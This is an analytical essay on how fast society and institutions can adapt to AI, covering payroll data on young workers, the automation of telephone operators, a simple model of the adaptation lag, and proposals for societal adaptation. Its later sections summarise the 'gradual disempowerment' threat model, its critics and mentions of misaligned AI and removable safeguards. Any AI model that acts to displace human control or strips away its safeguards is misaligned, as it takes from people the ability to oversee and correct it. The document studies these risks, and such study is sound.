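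This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against the pattern in the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop isn't unemployed. The government survey that Fairlie and Wu used is also much smaller, covering roughly 50,000 employed people of all ages each month, while ADP's records include at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, so AI can't explain any decline that began much earlier.

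If AI is responsible, then adopting it early has not protected young workers. In South Korea, workers in their twenties are the most likely to use AI, and less experienced workers save more time with it. But skill with a chatbot helps an applicant little if the employer has decided that a senior worker with the same chatbot doesn't need an assistant. Young people may therefore adopt AI fastest and still bear most of the adjustment, because employers control hiring. Hiring fewer junior workers could eventually hurt employers too, since people acquire tacit knowledge by doing junior jobs.

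Older workers may suffer more when they do lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest. Being unable to find another job at 50 is a different problem from being unable to find a first job at 24, and a single unemployment rate can hide both.

The timing of layoffs could also make the labour market look calmer than it is. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes a few AI-heavy industries where output per worker is climbing fast and payrolls are shrinking. If Briggs is right, years of slow change could end in a few months of heavy job losses. American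 payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000, so a downturn that would test his finding may be near.

### When machines replaced telephone operators

The automation of telephone exchanges is an older case that shows how long such an adjustment can take, and for whom. In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different times, using census records to follow what happened to the women.

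When a city switched to dialling, the number of young operators there fell by 50% to 80%. That removed about 2% of all the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly recruited. Yet women who came of age afterwards were no less likely to work, because growth in clerical jobs and in service work, such as waiting tables, replaced the lost jobs. But women who were already operators when their city switched were more likely than operators in other cities to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working ten years later.

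This is almost the reverse of the American payroll data on AI, in which existing workers have kept their jobs but fewer newcomers have found work. One likely reason is that a mechanical exchange did nearly all of an operator's job from the day it opened. AI so far does parts of many jobs, so a firm can keep its staff and recruit fewer people.

The telephone case also shows that a technology can spread slowly through a country and still replace workers suddenly. Almon Strowger patented an automatic exchange in 1891, AT&T began to install such equipment in 1919, and its last manual exchange closed in 1978. The whole process took 87 years, but operators in a city that switched in 1930 had to adjust at that point.

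When new telephone exchanges replaced operators, young women who would have taken those jobs could become typists instead, because the exchanges didn't reduce the demand for typing. Young people who can't find work in software or customer service today have fewer office jobs to turn to, because AI can also do other office work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has grown in occupations less exposed to AI, such as health aides, but not enough to fully offset the decline elsewhere.

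## Can adoption rates show whether institutions will be overtaken?

In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, 62% of working-age Americans used generative AI. That figure alone can't show whether institutions will be overtaken. An optimist could conclude that people adjust to AI quickly and expect the institutions they run to do the same, but a pessimist could use it to argue that AI has reached most people while schools and legislatures are still deciding what to do about it.

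### What each inference leaves out

Most of what lets people adopt AI quickly doesn't help institutions adapt, though the optimist assumes it does. A fifteen-year-old can start using a free chatbot in a minute, without asking anyone, and stop the next day. Her school needs a rule that applies to everybody and that teachers, parents and an exam board accept. It probably helps if the teachers writing the rule use chatbots themselves, but the national adoption rate is weak evidence of whether they do.

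The pessimist assumes that institutions don't respond faster when a technology spreads faster. Wide use can speed up a response, because people notice harm sooner and more voters care about it. It can also make a response harder. For example, American schools dropped their phone bans as more pupils got phones.

Earlier cases include every combination of fast or slow spread with an early or late response:

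| | Early response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast spread** | The EU banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without consent about six months after the Grok scandal | Australia set its minimum age for social media 13 years after half of American adults were using it |
| **Slow spread** | Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, when few people had used a computer | American states took about half a century to compensate workers injured by machinery |

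Four hand-picked cases can't show which combination is usual. They do show that the speed of adoption doesn't settle the matter by itself.

Adoption is still useful as a measure of exposure. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a thousand, it harms 100,000 people in a country with 100 million users and 1,000 in a country with a million. So the adoption rate helps a government work out how many people a year of delay would harm, but not how long the delay will last.

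### A simple model of the gap

A small model can show what else someone would need to know. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose society closes a fixed share of its gap to AI each year:

dA/dt = (C − A) / T

C is what AI can do, and A is the level of AI that society has adapted to, in the same units. T is the number of years society would take to close 63% of the gap between them if AI stopped improving. Society would close 86% of the gap in twice that time.

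If C grows by the same amount every year, A eventually grows by that amount too, but stays T years behind C. With T = 5, society in 2026 would be ready for the AI of 2021.

If C grows exponentially at rate g, A settles at a constant share of C. Call that share s. Since A = sC, A also grows at rate g, and the equation becomes g·s·C = (C − s·C)/T. Solving for s gives

A = C / (1 + gT)

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is 0.3 years, so the growth rate g is ln 2 / 0.3, or about 2.3 a year. If T is 5 years, 1 + gT is about 12.6, and A is about 8% of C. If AI could do tasks that take a person 100 hours, society would be ready only for AI that does tasks of about eight hours.

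The gap is smaller in years than it sounds, because AI was at the eight-hour level only about 1.1 years earlier. That figure comes from the formula for the lag in years, ln(1 + gT)/g. The table keeps T at five years and changes only how fast AI advances.

| Growth of C | A as a share of C | Years by which A trails C |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount every year | Rises towards 100% | 5.0 |
| Doubles every three years | 46% | 3.3 |
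| Doubles every year | 22% | 2.2 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 8% | 1.1 |

As AI speeds up, society falls further behind proportionally, but its lag in years shrinks. The shrinking lag is suspicious because, in the equation, society adapts faster the further behind it is, without limit, so A also doubles every 3.6 months. It is hard to imagine a regulator with 40 staff adapting that fast. If adaptation had a top speed, exponential growth in AI would eventually add almost a year to the lag every year.

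The choice of units matters just as much. Someone could reasonably measure AI in doublings instead of hours, on the view that going from one hour to two is as big a change for society as going from 50 to 100. Exponential growth is steady when measured in doublings, so the first row of the table applies and society is five years behind, or nearly 17 doublings. The growth rate and T are the same as before.

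Statisticians faced this problem with internet use. Sicherl (2003), in *Different Statistical Measures Provide Different Perspectives on Digital Divide*, proposed measuring a gap by how much later one group reaches the same level as another, and applied this measure to internet users in North America and Europe. Dolničar (2008) recommended tracking this lag alongside differences and ratios because the measures can disagree, as they did for the age gap in chatbot use. Both groups' internet use could be measured on the same accepted scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a similar gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them, but concede that neither has an agreed measure.

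### Which gap does the harm

"Too fast" could refer to any of these gaps, and which one matters depends on the harm. If banks will eventually learn to stop a scam that uses cloned voices, the number of victims depends mostly on how long the scam works, so the lag in years matters most. For an attack on a hospital's computers with the newest model, the ratio is more worrying, because defenses that are only a year behind may still be inadequate if AI has become about ten times more capable in that year.

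For homework, neither may matter much. Once a chatbot can write a passable school essay, a model a hundred times better does little further damage to the essay as a test of whether a pupil can write. A school that moves its essays into supervised classrooms has solved that problem for later models too. The relevant measure is the time between the first passable chatbot essay and the school's change of rules.

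Whether a gap is growing therefore doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about control, since existing safeguards may still be more than adequate as the gap widens, and an arrangement can be unsafe even if the gap stays the same.

T is the bigger unknown. If T were 1 year, A would be 30% of C and half a year behind. If T were 20 years, A would be 2% of C and 1.7 years behind. The delays measured so far in laws and schools range from a few weeks to decades, so society probably has no single T. For A to stay at half of C while AI doubles every 3.6 months, T would have to be about five months. Some school systems have produced a first rule on chatbots that quickly, but no legislature has done the same for AI in general.

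Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tried to use real dates in a model of this sort. In the model, the spread of AI and the coverage of the law both follow S-shaped curves, and the area between them is the "social burden". The law's curve starts when the EU AI Act entered into force, 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release, and takes two years to rise from 10% to 90% coverage. Starting that curve a year earlier reduces the burden by 64%, while shortening the rise to one year reduces it by only 30%.

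Much of that result comes from how the curves are drawn. Choosing an earlier start moves the law's halfway point by a year, and shortening the rollout by a year moves it by half a year. Kim says the model rests on theoretical assumptions rather than historical data. The AI curve is also questionable because it uses the growth of computing power as a stand-in for AI's effect on society. On that curve, AI was 94% of the way to full diffusion by the end of November 2025, when about 56% of working-age Americans used it. The 1.67-year delay also leaves out the EU's work on the Act before ChatGPT.

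### Waiting for a new generation

The speed at which a society can adapt through generational replacement is limited. If adult life lasts 60 years, about 1.7% of adults die each year and are replaced by people reaching adulthood. At that rate, replacing half of all adults takes 30 years, and only about 0.5% are replaced in the 3.6 months it takes AI's time horizon to double.

Cohort replacement doesn't speed up when AI development does. Institutions may also benefit less from it than these figures suggest, because the people who run them are seldom the youngest adults. A fifteen-year-old who uses a chatbot in 2026 will be 48 in 2059. If she is a head teacher by then, her own experience of having a chatbot at school will be with technology that is 33 years old.

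Staff turn over faster than populations. A school that loses a tenth of its teachers every year replaces about half of them in under seven years. But new teachers join a school with an existing timetable, exam system and rule book, so replacing staff doesn't necessarily change how the school works.

Waiting for "digital natives" to solve the problem would take decades. But adults also change their habits, as they did with social media. Adoption figures don't show whether institutions can do the same.

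### Where the comparison with social media breaks down

Social media is the obvious precedent because it spread quickly and recently, and there are good records of who used it. There are at least three reasons to be careful with the comparison.

First, social media was a fairly stable product. Feeds and video changed a good deal between 2011 and 2021, but someone who learned to use Facebook at 55 could still use it at 65, and a parent's rule about phones at bedtime still applied. By contrast, a teacher who learned in 2023 to spot chatbot essays by their invented references may already need another method.

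Lingenfelter (2026), in *When Governance Falls Behind*, similarly contrasts AI with the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 after engineers opposed launching in the cold. The shuttle "did not redesign its own booster joints" while NASA argued about them, but AI can change during the argument, so a regulator may act on an accurate report about a model that nobody uses any more. Lingenfelter concludes that an institution has to notice, decide and act before the thing it governs has materially changed.

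Much depends on what "materially" means, since general rules, such as a bank's duty to refund fraud victims, can still apply after many models have been replaced. Challenger also doesn't fit well with the view that speed is the problem, because the joint hardly changed and the warning still failed. Institutions were slow to respond to social media too, even though the product was stable. If AI is harder to govern, that record gives little reason for confidence, but it also suggests that slower changes in AI would not be enough.

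The second difference is that AI probably affects non-users much more widely than social media does, although social media can affect them too, as Haidt argues about teenage girls. A man who has never opened a chatbot can be rejected for a job by a screening program, lose his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, or lose customers to a competitor who uses AI. Adoption surveys don't measure these effects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusing AI can put people at a disadvantage when others use it, so some adoption may reflect pressure more than enthusiasm.

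The last difference is more hopeful. AI can help institutions with work that Facebook couldn't, such as reading 10,000 public comments on a draft rule or searching a hospital's software for flaws. In the model, this would make T shorter as C grows. If T fell fast enough, the share of AI's abilities that society could handle would rise instead of staying at 8%. The evidence so far is mixed, since AI has found software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

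### Gradual disempowerment

An institution can also adopt AI quickly, run smoothly and still stop serving people. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, to distinguish it from the sudden AI takeover that most writing on the subject describes. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote, choose what to buy and so on.
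2. They also do so because they need people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
3. As AI gets better and cheaper than people at this work, competition pushes each institution to use AI instead.
4. People then lose the influence that came from being needed, and votes and consumer choices have less behind them.
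5. Losses in one area make the others worse. A company that earns its money with AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, for example, and a culture made largely by AI can make this seem normal.
6. The loss could become permanent, without any AI having set out to take power.

Their evidence for the second step includes rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Governments that depend less on their citizens' labour tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, since Norway has a lot of oil and is very democratic, and its institutions were strong before it found any.

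If the argument is right, adoption figures could be badly misleading. A ministry that drafted all its rules with AI would appear to be keeping up. Each decision to hand over a task might be sensible, because the AI is quicker and makes fewer mistakes, but together those decisions could leave no one in the ministry able to refuse.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests how this might begin. People will probably compete with colleagues who work with AI before they have to compete with independent AI agents. If these human-AI teams win because they are more efficient, and their output reflects the AI's values more than the people's, important work could drift away from what people want while they are still nominally doing it.

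Kulveit and colleagues also write that a society can build up "cultural antibodies" against something harmful, but that this takes time. The idea fits social media as well. AI may produce new harms faster than people learn to resist the old ones. Their proposed remedies include AI delegates that represent people's interests.

None of this has happened yet on the scale described. Most of the argument applies only if AI can replace nearly all human work, and in Denmark chatbots have so far had almost no effect on pay or hours. The argument is a reason to track how much institutions depend on people, which hardly anyone measures.

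### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts the point about dependence on labour but doubts that everybody would lose power as a result. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. So unless the AI is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), the likely result is that a few people hold enormous power. The notes rate everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

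This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers much less reassurance about institutions. If a parliament answered to twelve rich people, it would have failed as a parliament, and most citizens would have as little say as if nobody were in charge.

The objection also depends on institutions with formal power keeping actual power. British taxes still go to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set them. However, English kings lost that power through a civil war and a revolution, so this isn't an example of power being lost unnoticed.

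Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out this sort of conflict. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, organised opposition and people changing their minds about AI. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the AI arrives, which makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. This doesn't necessarily make the future safer, since a society can fight hard over AI and end up with worse institutions. The possibility of a backlash is also a reason not to extend any adoption curve too far, because people who turn against a technology can stop using it.

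*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes a more practical objection, that a gradual problem gives people time to notice it, understand it better, and respond with AI's help. This is persuasive for harms that leave people able to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing that ability. In the model, AI's help would shorten T and growing dependence on AI would lengthen it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

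The notes also raise the question of whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that actually served their interests might govern better. Someone who cares only about results could accept this arrangement, but anyone who thinks people should be able to change their minds about who governs them would want to know how people could take the decisions back.

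### What adaptation would consist of

If adoption is a poor measure of adaptation, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers the best alternative so far. It defines adaptation as reducing the damage from the same amount of AI use. Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, where building sea walls is a separate task from cutting emissions.

They think society needs the equivalent of sea walls because AI gets harder to control at the source as it gets cheaper to develop. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Developers can put safeguards on their own models, but others can remove some of these cheaply or release models without any.

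Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy to three dangers. The table gives some of their examples.

| Danger | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media that sways an election | Make interference a crime | Help voters verify genuine footage | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
| Cyberattacks on power or hospitals | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Use AI to find and patch flaws first | Keep backup power and rehearse repairs |
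| AI making high-stakes decisions alone | Limit automation until the systems have proved trustworthy | Require human oversight and protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI decision-makers |

They offer these as illustrations and don't claim that any would work. The last row comes closest to answering gradual disempowerment, but it also shows how hard the problem is. An official who has to approve 300 AI decisions a day will probably approve nearly all of them, so a rule requiring human oversight could result in officials signing off on decisions without judging them.

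They describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures whether it worked. They call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". A delay at any stage could make T long. With smoking, society took decades to put measures into practice after the danger was widely understood, so more research would have done little to speed up adaptation.

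Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI may create problems faster than institutions can carry out solutions. This would be especially serious where early damage is hard to reverse, as when mass job losses lead to political instability. They also recommend that companies release their strongest models in stages, to give everyone else time to adapt. Although their paper is about adapting to AI, this recommendation would also slow the spread of AI a little.

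Adaptation, as they define it, can be measured, but adoption surveys don't measure it. A bank could test its staff every year with the same mock scam, using the same 2026 voice-cloning model. If fewer of them fell for it each time, the bank would be adapting. It could also run the test each year with the newest model available. If staff got better at resisting the old voice but worse at resisting the newest one, the bank would be adapting but still falling behind the technology, and it would know by how much.
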